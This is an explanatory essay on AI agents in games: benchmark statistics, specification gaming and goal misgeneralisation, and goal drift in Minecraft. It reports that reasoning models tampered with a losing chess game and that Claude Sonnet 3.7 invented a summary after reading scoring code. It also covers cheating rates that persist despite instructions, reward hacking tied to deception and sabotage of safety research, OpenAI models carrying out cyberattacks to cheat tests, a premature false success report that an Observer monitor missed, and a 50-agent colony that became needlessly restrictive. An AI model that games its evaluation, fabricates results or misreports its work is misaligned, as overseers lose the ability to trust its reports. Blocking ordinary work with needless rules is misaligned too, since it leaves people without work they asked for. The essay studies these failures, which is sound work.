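PokéAgent's organisers limited each team to one account in the qualifying round, because a team with twenty accounts could have kept whichever one got luckiest. During practice, teams could open as many accounts as they liked to test new ideas.

The organisers also entered their own agents and kept several of the strongest private. Many teams finished just above the best public agent, and a clear gap separated them from the teams that could compete with the private ones. This must be partly because teams built their entries from the public agents, as 13 of the 16 qualifiers did. The results also suggest that teams can tune their agents against opponents they can download, and that hidden opponents make the test harder to game.

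Under the qualifying rules, two places went to the teams with the highest Elo ratings, and the next six to those with the highest Bradley–Terry ratings. The organisers considered Elo less accurate but kept it because it lets a team recover from a bad start, which encourages people to keep playing. Bradley–Terry ratings also required at least 250 battles, more than some teams could manage.

Running a language model through 250 battles can be expensive. At about $1.25 per battle, GPT-5.2 would cost roughly $312, while Qwen3.5 Plus would cost $3.50 for all 250. The organisers' own tests of language models often used fewer than 250 battles. If their cost table covers every battle, GPT-5.2 played about 130 on the long-timer leaderboard and MiniMax M2.5 played about 11, which is too few to support much confidence in its rating.

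The finals were knockout matches in which the first agent to win 50 battles advanced. A knockout is exciting to watch but is unreliable for ranking anyone but the winner. FoulPlay narrowly beat PA-Agent in a semifinal, then beat Q 50 to 14 in the final. Q placed second, although PA-Agent had given FoulPlay a much harder match.

In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for machine-learning competitions, opened a public league called Game Arena, where models have played chess and poker. It ranks them using an all-play-all format, in which every model plays many matches against every other, so a model's rank doesn't depend on which opponents it happens to draw. This format is slower than a knockout and probably duller to watch, but it gives a much better ranking. The game environments and harnesses are open source.

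### What seven matches can show

In late October 2026, researchers from the startup investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs set teams of GPT and Claude agents against each other in Mindustry, a strategy game about fighting and defending a base. The GPT team won six of seven matches, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. Mindustry is a separate game from Minecraft, as *50 ИИ-агентов попытались построить цивилизацию в Minecraft, но увязли в бюрократии* (2026), a Russian report on the same experiment, states, but the Tom's Hardware article treats it as part of Minecraft.

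A score of six to one is less decisive than it sounds. If the two teams were equally good, each match would be like a coin toss, and seven tosses have 128 possible outcomes. In seven of these outcomes GPT wins exactly six matches, and in one it wins all seven, so it would do at least this well in 8 of the 128 cases, or 6.25% of the time. The chance that either team would do so is 12.5%, which is the more relevant figure if nobody had predicted which team would win.

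Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these matches alone would give GPT six times Claude's strength and an 86% chance of winning the next match. The usual 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 42% to over 99%, so the results are consistent with a GPT team that nearly always wins or one that is slightly worse than its opponent.

More matches would narrow this down quickly. The table compares the Mindustry result with a hypothetical series twice as long and with PA-Agent's win in a PokéAgent final.

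| Result | Share of matches won | Chance that one named side does at least this well if the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 6–1 (Mindustry) | 86% | 6.25% |
| 12–2 (imaginary) | 86% | 0.65% |
| 50–28 (PokéAgent final) | 64% | 0.84% |

PA-Agent won a much smaller share of its battles than the GPT team did, but its result is stronger evidence because it played 78 battles. Seven matches between large teams give only seven results, however many agents play, because teammates share a plan and win or lose together.

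It's even harder to say why the GPT team won. The researchers thought the GPT agents acted like a hive, while the Claude agents followed one leader but made decisions democratically, and that the hive worked better in Mindustry. They may be right, but the two teams also ran on different models, and nobody tested Claude agents working as a hive or GPT agents working democratically under one leader.

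The same researchers also had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents at Bed Wars, a Minecraft mode in which each team defends its own base and attacks the other's. The GPT agents played more aggressively and the Claude agents more defensively. During the match, a bug in the tools stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents worked out the cause and told each other how to get around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. The match therefore partly tested which agents coped better with broken tools, which is a useful skill but not what a Bed Wars score is supposed to measure.

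The researchers published their code, so anyone can fix the bug and play more matches. A convincing follow-up would include several dozen matches, swap the starting positions, and give each model both styles of leadership.

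## When the score or the learned goal is not what people wanted

In *specification gaming*, an agent scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that happened to match the intended one during training, then competently pursues it in a new situation where the two differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by the agent's reward, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralisation.

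Many researchers call specification gaming *reward hacking*, although some keep that term for exploits during training. The classic example of each failure comes from a small video game. Both examples are old, and both involve agents that learned one game from scratch by trial and error.

### The boat that never finished its race

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to maximise this score. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

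The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way.

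The learning itself worked very well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that "hacking" is therefore the wrong word, because the model finds the maximum of the reward function and people don't like where that maximum is. The model gets no signal of that dislike, since training strengthens whatever scored well. This seems right for the boat, because the agent was never given the rules or aim of a race and had only points to learn from.

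DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a mistake in *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is *potential-based*. In a potential-based scheme, the designers assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is then:

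γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is a number no greater than 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses on the return whatever it gained on the way out, so it gains nothing by circling. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat could score points from the same targets on every lap.

Rewarding the boat for distance would have stopped the loop, but this only works if somebody knows what to measure. The boat could still ram every other boat on the way to the finish.

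### The coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen before. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and hitting any obstacle in between is fatal. Only collecting the coin gives a reward. Unlike the CoastRunners score, this reward matches exactly what the designers wanted.

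Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels like these, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right and getting the coin had always led to the same reward, so training hadn't taught the agent which goal people wanted.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), measured this. Its agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character that runs to the right often runs into the coin by accident, so the trained agent's score would be misleading on its own. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

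The coin had also always been next to a wall during training, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right" as the goal it had learned. A second part of the system, the *critic*, estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different wrong goals.

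An agent that has simply stopped working will also get a low reward. The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore has a second condition, that the agent still acts as though it has a goal. If τ is the path the agent takes, then:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ)

An agent counts as goal-directed if its path is more likely to come from something pursuing a goal than from a device that pursues none. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a tiny grid world. An agent that went competently to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck had about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, so the case that the CoinRun agent is goal-directed depends on experiments like the permeable wall.

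The agent's behaviour in CoinRun was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels improved it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Other games needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. As they widened the area around that corner where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

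Designers also have to know which features to vary in training. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, which the training had never separated.

### Penalties, judges and pictures

In 2021, Sony's agent GT Sophy beat some of the world's best players of Gran Turismo, a realistic car-racing game. Rewarding progress around the track is better than rewarding targets, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid pushing a rival off the road, so Sony's developers had to add penalties for collisions and unfair driving.

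This repair required somebody to turn racing etiquette into numbers, which are hard to get right. If the penalty for contact is too small, the agent will still hit other cars to overtake them. If it is too large, the agent may give way to any opponent who drives at it. A penalty for every collision also punishes the agent when another car hits it. And the penalties only cover the bad behaviour that the developers thought of. In its post on the boat, OpenAI warns of a related problem: an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn to treat leaving the road as a minor fault even where the stakes are higher.

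The MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 had no programmed reward. They set Minecraft tasks that are easy to describe but hard to define in code, such as building an attractive waterfall, and had people judge videos of the results. Contestants could use almost any method, including writing their own reward function, but could not extract extra information about the state of the world from the simulator.

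Human judging is slow and expensive, so a contest can collect far fewer judgements from people than from a program. But OpenAI thought that very little human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from circling. This is plausible because anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing.

Some failures are harder to see. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but instead fooled a human observer by hovering in front of it. BASALT judges face the same difficulty, since a video shows only the camera's view. The agents in the contests were much worse than human players, so the contests couldn't show whether judges would catch a skilled agent whose work only looked right.

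Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents a more recent way to avoid specifying a reward function, which is to give the model a picture of the goal. Training on internet video treats a later frame of each video as the goal for the earlier part, and the model learns roughly how likely it is to reach that frame. A user can then give it an image, such as a house with a wooden floor, and the model tries to make the game look like the image.

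The report on the model still has a section on reward hacking, so the company evidently didn't consider the problem solved. That makes sense, because a goal given as a picture is still a specification and can be incomplete. An image of a finished floor shows how one view should look at the end, but not whether the model may tear down a neighbour's house for the wood.

### Models that know what people meant

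The agent controlling the boat had no way of learning that it was supposed to race. The recent cases are different because they involve language models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about games, including what counts as cheating.

In 2025, researchers reported that some reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they act, tampered with a chess game they were losing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that this was a single toy setting and introduces eight new settings, most of which resemble office work or coding. The paper counts an action as specification gaming if the evaluation scores it highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it.

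In one setting, a model must complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model learns that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring code, and made up a summary. All the frontier models in the study gamed the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models did it least.

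The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training used coding problems, so the models may have learned specification gaming from them.

Telling a model not to exploit its environment substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Rogero reproduces a more discouraging result from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In one task from 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 70% when the prompt said "Please do not reward hack." The differences between the prompts may be due to chance, but neither request came close to stopping the cheating.

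It is therefore hard to claim that nobody told these models what people wanted. The other half of the argument in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* still holds. If exploits earned rewards during training, an instruction in the prompt has to overcome a tendency that training strengthened. The developers are still responsible for that tendency, but a user whose clear instruction the model ignored has a different problem from the one OpenAI had in 2016.

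### When a shortcut counts as cheating

An unexpected way to win isn't always bad. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol astonished professional Go players, and they admired it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use a definition that depends entirely on what people intended, and a game usually contains no record of that.

Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, have long dealt with this problem. They often use glitches, but only in categories that permit them. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) compares AI agents with human records in nine games. Its Pokémon record comes from a category without glitches, while its Mario Kart 64 record comes from one that allows players to skip parts of the track. A trick that sets a record in one category of a game would disqualify the player in another. Game studios also disagree, as some have patched the exploits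 that speedrunners found and others have deliberately kept them.

The benchmark reports no case of an agent using a glitch. In Mario Kart 64, every model drove without shortcuts, even though the human record uses one that skips most of the track. Good sportsmanship is probably not the reason.

No model finished the Mario Kart track from scratch, so the only results come from models that were given a completed run and tried to improve it by editing its sequence of button presses. In other games, models did worse when they started from an example like this. Seven models that started from the same slow run of SuperTux, a platform game, all finished within 12% of its time. Most of the models that built their own route finished about four to five times faster than they did from the example. So the Mario Kart agents probably missed the shortcut because they stayed close to the run they had been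 given.

The agents might also have found the shortcut with more attempts. When Fujinuma and colleagues let models test up to 200 candidate runs per turn in SuperTux, the models moved away from the slow example. The benchmark is meant to find agents that "think outside the box", so a shortcut would presumably have counted in their favour. The result is evidence of what the agents could find in a limited number of attempts, and almost no evidence of whether they would break a rule.

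The Minecraft team that beat the Ender Dragon had written instructions not to exploit flaws, but it can be unclear what counts as exploiting one. To collect pearls from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport toward anyone who looks at them, the agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high. An Enderman is nearly three blocks tall and can't get in, so the agents could wait inside for the Endermen to come to them. Most people would call this clever, but apart from the fact that nobody objects to it, it is hard to say how it differs from exploiting a flaw.

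The software imposed other limits on the team. Faldor and colleagues disabled cheat commands, so we can infer little about the agents' restraint from the absence of such commands in their programs.

Permission may also affect what a model learns from an exploit. Rogero describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. One countermeasure, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that the hacks are acceptable. This worked better than the alternatives, although it has known gaps and researchers don't fully understand why it works. One natural explanation is that exploiting a game teaches a model to ignore instructions if the exploit was forbidden, but to follow them if it was allowed. Speedrunners likewise distinguish glitch runs, whose rules allow exploits, from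 cheating.

### Using these cases as evidence

The clip of the burning boat is an easy way to show a lay audience that a reasonable-looking score can reward absurd behavior, and that an agent may find that behavior before its designers do. It doesn't show that the agent meant to cheat. It also doesn't show how often such failures happen, since people retell the amusing ones and forget the many agents that just played the game.

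Rogero connects the boat to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on other companies, apparently to cheat on tests. In both cases, developers trained or tested a system on a measure that stood in for what they wanted. But early agents found their exploits more or less by accident, as Rogero acknowledges, whereas recent models sometimes write out a plan to fool the grader. The boat is a good introduction to the problem, but evidence of how serious it is today has to come from current models.

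That evidence is mixed. Rogero lists one report in which more capable models cheated more, except for GPT models, and another with the same pattern, except for Claude models. A third found that more capable models cheated less. A single game can't settle whether more capable models cheat more, and one embarrassing run doesn't show how a whole generation of models behaves.

Games can provide better evidence if researchers write down before the run which shortcuts they will count as failures and whether the agent knows this. They also need to measure the outcome they wanted separately from the score. In CoastRunners, that would have been the boat's position in the race. In CoinRun, a few runs with the coin moved would show whether the agent goes to the coin.

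A control condition helps too. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model sorting a user's email finds a message that recommends replacing the user's AI email assistant, which is the model itself. The model might tell the user to ignore the message just because it looks like advertising. So the researchers also ran a version in which the message recommends replacing a different assistant, and counted only the difference between the two versions. A game could include a similar control by offering the same level with and without a tempting exploit.

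The test also has to be hard enough to reveal cheating, because an agent that can win fairly has little reason to cheat. According to Rogero, models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. The chess models were losing when they tampered with the game, and in another of the eight settings a model cannot reach its sales quota with honest sales.

In the Minecraft run, the monitoring agent flagged no specification gaming, but the team was playing on Easy difficulty and had found an honest way to kill the dragon. A version of the game in which the dragon can't die would be a much better test of whether the agents would report failure or try to fake the win.

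## Keeping to a goal and its limits over long tasks in Minecraft

The boat in CoastRunners learned the wrong behaviour in training and then stuck to it. On a long task, a language model can instead start out following its instructions and gradually move away from them, even though nobody has changed them, which is called *goal drift*. It matters most for agents that work alone for hours, because anyone who checks only the first few steps will find nothing wrong.

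### A box to fill with diamonds

In a small hackathon project, Andrzejewski gave a language model the role of an all-powerful god in Minecraft named "Diamond Maximizer" and told it to fill a marked box with diamonds while leaving the rest of the world alone. People might one day give a far more capable AI a similar order, without much caring how it does the job as long as nothing outside the area changes.

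The agent acted by typing commands, mainly /fill, which fills the space between two opposite corners with one type of block. After each set of commands, the software sent the model the word "Continue", and the model wrote the next set. The objective stayed at the top of the model's input. Below it, the software kept the last ten actions and discarded anything older, so the input always fit in the context window.

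The box runs from −50 to 50 in both horizontal directions and from −64 to 256 vertically. Counting the blocks at both ends, it contains:

101 × 101 × 321 = 3,274,521 blocks

One /fill command can change at most 32,768 blocks. The number of blocks in the box divided by that limit is 99.9, so even a perfect plan needs 100 commands. A practical plan could use flat layers three blocks thick, which contain 30,603 blocks each and would fill the box in 107 commands. The prompt mentions cubes of 32 × 32 × 32, which don't fit the box evenly, so an agent that used them would need 4 × 4 × 11 = 176 commands.

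If each action was a single command, the job took at least ten times as many commands as the agent's memory could hold. Halfway through, the agent could no longer look back to see which parts it had filled, and it got no pictures of the world. It could still finish by working in a fixed order, because its latest command would show where the next one should go, but only if it never broke that order.

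The early attempts failed for a different reason. The agent created chests full of diamonds, attached diamonds to creatures and copied existing diamond structures. Some of this affected areas outside the box, and the game crashed. Andrzejewski rewrote the prompt to emphasise /fill, which helped prevent the crashes.

With the new prompt, the agent placed only diamond blocks for its first five to ten actions. At action 14 it began to place diamond ore, as it did at roughly the same point in several trials. At action 22 it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it moved on to building something like a castle from valuable-looking materials, including gold, glass and end stone, a pale rock from the area where the game's dragon lives.

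The diamond ore may not count as drift. The published prompt sets a goal of "as many diamonds as possible", includes an instruction to be creative, and has no rule that only solid diamond blocks count. Ore contains diamonds, so a literal reading of the prompt could include it. Gold ore is much harder to justify, and a glass castle clearly doesn't fit the request. Andrzejewski lists unclear wording about acceptable blocks as a flaw of the first prompt, but the final prompt has the same flaw.

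Some of the agent's commands also reached outside the box for a reason unrelated to drift. They used @e, which applies a command to every creature and object instead of to a place. The prompt told the agent to use only coordinates inside the box, but a command aimed at @e needs no coordinates, so the agent could obey that instruction and still affect things far away. Whoever writes a limit like this has to think of every kind of action that could cross it. Recording what changes outside the box, whichever command caused it, would be safer.

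### Did the second model fix it?

Andrzejewski solved this by adding a separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to periodically check the agent's actions and remind it of the goal if it had strayed. The checker had no memory of earlier checks, which may have helped because repeated exposure to the gold and glass could not affect its judgment. The agent failed all five attempts in the first simulations and completed all five in the final ones, which used the checker.

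Although there were only ten attempts, something Andrzejewski changed almost certainly worked. If the changes had made no difference, the chance that all five successes would fall in the second group is 1 in 252. It is less clear which change helped, because the prompt had changed as well as the checker. The drift did appear under a revised prompt, so better wording alone was probably not enough. But a simple timer that repeated the goal every few actions might have worked as well as a second model, and nobody tried that.

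The post also makes conflicting claims about the checker. It reports that the checker "completely eliminated the goal drift issues", but elsewhere that it prevented crashes and had trouble recognising subtle drift. Both could be true if the checker missed the ore but caught the gold, and catching the gold was enough to get the agent back to work. Readers can't tell, because the post doesn't report how often the checker stepped in or what it missed. The checker also overlooked the @e commands at first.

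Andrzejewski thinks the drift begins by chance. A language model writes by picking one likely piece of text after another, but occasionally it picks an unlikely one, such as "diamond_ore" where "diamond_block" was expected. The odd choice stays in the history and makes the next odd choice more likely. This is plausible, but Andrzejewski did not test it, and one detail counts against it. Rare accidents should happen at different times in different trials, but the drift began at about action 14 each time. That is shortly after the agent's earliest actions started to drop out of its ten-action memory, which might be a coincidence. A simple test would be to add one block of ore to the history at action 3 and see whether the drift starts sooner.

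The model was shown the goal at every step, so forgetting, at least in the ordinary sense, can't be the explanation.

### Measuring drift against a baseline

Andrzejewski described drift from what the agent built. Measuring drift requires a task where every action counts for or against the goal, and a record of how the agent behaves without pressure toward another goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built such a test around a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions name one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. In each simulated quarter, the agent buys and sells stocks while news stories and emails push it toward a competing goal, such as profit. None of these messages explicitly tells the agent to change its goal.

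The drift score compares two runs:

goal drift = φ<sub>b</sub> − φ<sub>e</sub>

φ<sub>b</sub> is the share of the agent's available money that goes into the right stocks in a baseline run without pressure, and φ<sub>e</sub> is the same share in the run under test. An agent that puts 80% into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it has a drift of 0.2. If it does better under pressure, its drift is zero. A Minecraft version could use the share of newly placed blocks that are diamond, and separately count changes outside the box.

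All four models that Arike and colleagues tested drifted to some degree. When the researchers simply stated in the prompt that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When they called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely, the scores fell sharply, by a statistically significant amount in every case. Andrzejewski's prompt encouraged creativity, which is nearly the opposite approach, so a stricter prompt might have prevented some of the drift in Minecraft too.

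In a harder version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal for up to 64 quarters and then switch back to its real one. GPT-4o mini, a small model, drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), although it was sometimes slow to sell the old ones. Andrzejewski names the same Claude model among those that completed the diamond task with a checker. If it drifted in Minecraft without a checker, it did so after a few dozen actions, yet it mostly kept to its goal for far longer in the stock simulation, so the length of the task can't explain the difference.

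Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the instructions and the agent's current step is probably not the main problem. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random strings, and the agent did worse the more strings there were. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of what they have already done, which is close to Andrzejewski's explanation. But most of the correlations behind this result are not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

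Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, kept to its goal with hardly any drift through 30 quarters of pressure.

The same models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. GPT-4o mini managed the fund for 30 quarters and strayed from its goal, then another model took over with the same history for ten more quarters. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning and Qwen3-235B, a large open model, kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test where the goal changed.

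In that longer test, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the wrong stocks that the earlier agent had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, though it could also be seen as just a failure to clean up earlier mistakes. A similar agent in Minecraft would go back to placing diamond but leave the misplaced gold. A checker that only restates the goal might not get the agent to remove it.

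Inherited drift was much weaker in a second environment, where an agent decides the order in which a hospital emergency room treats patients. The agent has instructions to put insured patients first but faces pressure to put the sickest first, so an agent that "drifts" does what most people would consider right. A drift score measures only how far an agent has moved from its instructions, not whether those instructions were good.

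Both studies are limited to choices between two goals, where the correct action is usually obvious, and the models they tested are at least a year old. They still offer two ideas for longer and messier runs in Minecraft, namely that an agent's recent history affects what it does next and that this history can come from another agent.

### Four agents and a dragon

The team of four Gemini 4 Argon agents that beat Minecraft in October 2026 had a much longer task than the diamond agent. From a random starting point, a player has to complete thirteen stages across three separate worlds, and each stage depends on earlier ones. In 27 hours and 14 minutes, the agents made about 24,000 calls to the model and wrote 2,783 programs. The server's log recorded the win, so it could be verified without relying on the agents' reports.

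They also had better memory. Faldor and colleagues gave each agent private notes, plus notes that the whole team could read and edit. Each agent condensed its history when it grew too long, and was instructed to save unfinished work and next steps in the notes first. The agents wrote down where they had put chests and portals, and how to get around faults in their tools. Nineteen minutes in, one agent, gyldenia, warned the others about a quirk in how the software crafts items. A function that fixes this quirk appears in 655 of the team's programs, and all four agents used it.

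The notes helped the team recover from many failures. About 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the agents died 605 times, an average of once per agent every 11 minutes. Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026) lists the main causes of death as ordinary monsters (351), the dragon (69), drowning (67), falls into the void (57, some of them deliberate) and lava (47).

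When players die, they drop everything they were carrying, and the items vanish after a few minutes. One agent drowned while holding all twelve Eyes of Ender that the team needed to open the final portal. Two agents sent the items' exact location and the time they would disappear to a third agent, which picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. Andrzejewski's agent had no teammates and no notes, so it could not have done anything like this.

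The agents kept to their goal but were not always good at reaching it. They opened the portal after 13 hours and 17 minutes, then spent nearly 14 hours on the dragon, which was being healed by crystals on top of tall pillars. Players' guides to Minecraft cover these crystals, but no agent pointed out the healing until about 21 hours into the run, when one worked out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt. By then, the team had spent more than seven hours fighting a dragon that kept returning to full health. A drift score would not have measured this problem, because the agents pursued the right objective throughout.

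The main fault in the team's conduct was two false reports, described in the first section. The agent that announced a success too early blamed "an unguarded script branch", meaning that it had written the announcement into a program in advance and the program posted it without checking whether the success had happened. That looks more like a programming mistake than a lie. Any agent that acts by writing code runs the same risk, because it writes its report before it knows the result.

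Unlike Andrzejewski's checker, the Observer could report problems but not correct the players' strategy. Its finding of no specification gaming would be more convincing if anyone knew how often it misses problems. The players themselves caught both false reports. The paper describes the human check as a review of the logs in one place and of a sample of them in another. To test the Observer, researchers could insert a few false claims into the record and count how many it finds.

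Faldor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The run used Easy difficulty, on which monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The agents' code reported exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, even behind solid rock, and a route-finder steered the agents around obstacles. The model started with a great deal of knowledge about Minecraft. The server restarted six times. The result also comes from a single run, which can't show how reliably the team would win. It was the first launch the researchers tried, so they did not pick the best of many, but a setup that wins only one time in five could also have won on its first try.

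How long the task takes also depends on the agents and their tools, so the Gemini team's 27 hours doesn't measure the difficulty of Minecraft alone. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* compares the run with two earlier dragon kills by hobbyists. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made tools for the game and took less than four hours on Normal difficulty. The other paired a planner with a second model that chose the actions. It was played on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most monsters, in a world known to be good for speedruns.

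### Fifty agents and one piece of bone meal

At the end of October 2026, Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs, the groups behind the matches between GPT and Claude agents, published another Minecraft experiment. They put 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into a survival world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation.

The agents had no assigned roles. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that they could explore, gather materials, build, run programs, message each other and store shared documents. They also had a directory of all the agents, and Ada came to lead the colony because her name was first in it. Of the other 49 agents, 46 sent their first direct message to her. Ada received 616 direct messages during the run, wrote a plan for the settlement and soon began to decide what the others could build.

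The colony began by cutting down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. Then night fell, and monsters came out. Twenty-two of the run's 34 deaths happened before minute 20, according to Berliner Zeitung. Death was a minor setback, since an agent lost its equipment but came straight back. Still, the agents abandoned many of their ambitious projects after that first night, Tom's Hardware reports.

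After the third night, which would be about an hour into the run, Ada formally ordered the agents to stop digging and exploring far away, and to wait in closed, lit shelters until they got a safe task. Ámbito reports that fewer agents then died, but fewer gathered anything, and food ran short. The colony responded with more administration. An agent named Ines kept records of who was hungry and which chest held which fish. Some agents asked for permission before they removed grass. Four agents took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant.

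The incident that led to the most paperwork began when Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent named Noor, and another agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it. The colony held a review, then required food to go into labelled chests and banned throwing it. According to Berliner Zeitung, a form of "throw" appeared in seven messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, of which 85 were warnings.

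The researchers say the colony resembled the coding agents they work with, which can also fixate on one step or role and become too careful once something seems risky, but this is an impression they did not measure. Berliner Zeitung points out that the experiment was one run with one model. Other models might build a very different society. Fortune (2026) describes five 15-day simulations by the company Emergence AI in which agents also governed themselves, though not in Minecraft. In a single run each, a population of Claude agents formed a stable democracy without any crime, while a population of Grok agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days.

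It is also hard to tell whether the colony drifted from its goal. Each step made some sense as a way to build a civilisation, because a settlement needs living people, food and rules. Arike and colleagues are concerned about *intrinsification*, in which an agent adopts a means to its goal as a goal in itself. The colony may be an example, with survival becoming the goal. But "thriving" has no definition here, so nobody can calculate how far the agents moved from it. The researchers could have measured this by deciding in advance to count buildings, stored food and hungry agents every ten minutes. A second colony in a world without monsters would then have shown how much the first night mattered.

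### What the three cases show together

| | Diamond agent | Dragon team | Colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Several, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Agents | 1, later with a checker | 4 and an Observer | 50 |
| Goal | Fill a box with diamonds | Defeat the dragon | Build a thriving civilisation |
| Proof of success | The blocks in the box | An entry in the server log | None defined |
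| Memory | Last ten actions | Private and shared notes | Shared documents |
| What happened | Other blocks from about action 14 | Win after 27 h 14 min | Retreat to shelters, food shortage |

Task length alone does not predict whether an agent will keep to its goal. The diamond agent left its goal after 14 actions, while the dragon team kept to a goal through thousands of programs.

The cases also fit the idea that an agent's history strongly influences what it does next. The diamond agent, for example, placed one kind of ore and then another. The dragon team and the colony both responded to deaths by writing rules for everyone to follow, but the results were very different. The team wrote rules for how to keep going, such as approaching the dragon only when it was perched, while the colony mostly wrote rules about what to avoid. Shared notes can spread a useful fix or too much caution to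 every agent that reads them, and the work on inherited drift suggests that even a capable model may not check what it reads there.

The colony's caution had drawbacks. It sent about 19 times as many messages per agent per hour as the dragon team, and some of its members were still hungry at the end. The dragon team died about 24 times as often per agent per hour, but it won. Death does little lasting harm in Minecraft, so the dragon team's persistence was the better policy there. The same persistence could be dangerous in an agent that manages a company's servers, where a single failure might be permanent and an order to stop and wait could be right.

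The three experiments are not enough to conclude that a clear goal with a definite end prevents drift. The dragon team had such a goal and the colony did not, but the diamond agent drifted even though its goal was fairly clear. The experiments also differ in their models, tools, memory, goals and numbers of agents, so any of these could explain the results. The dragon team and the colony have only one run each.

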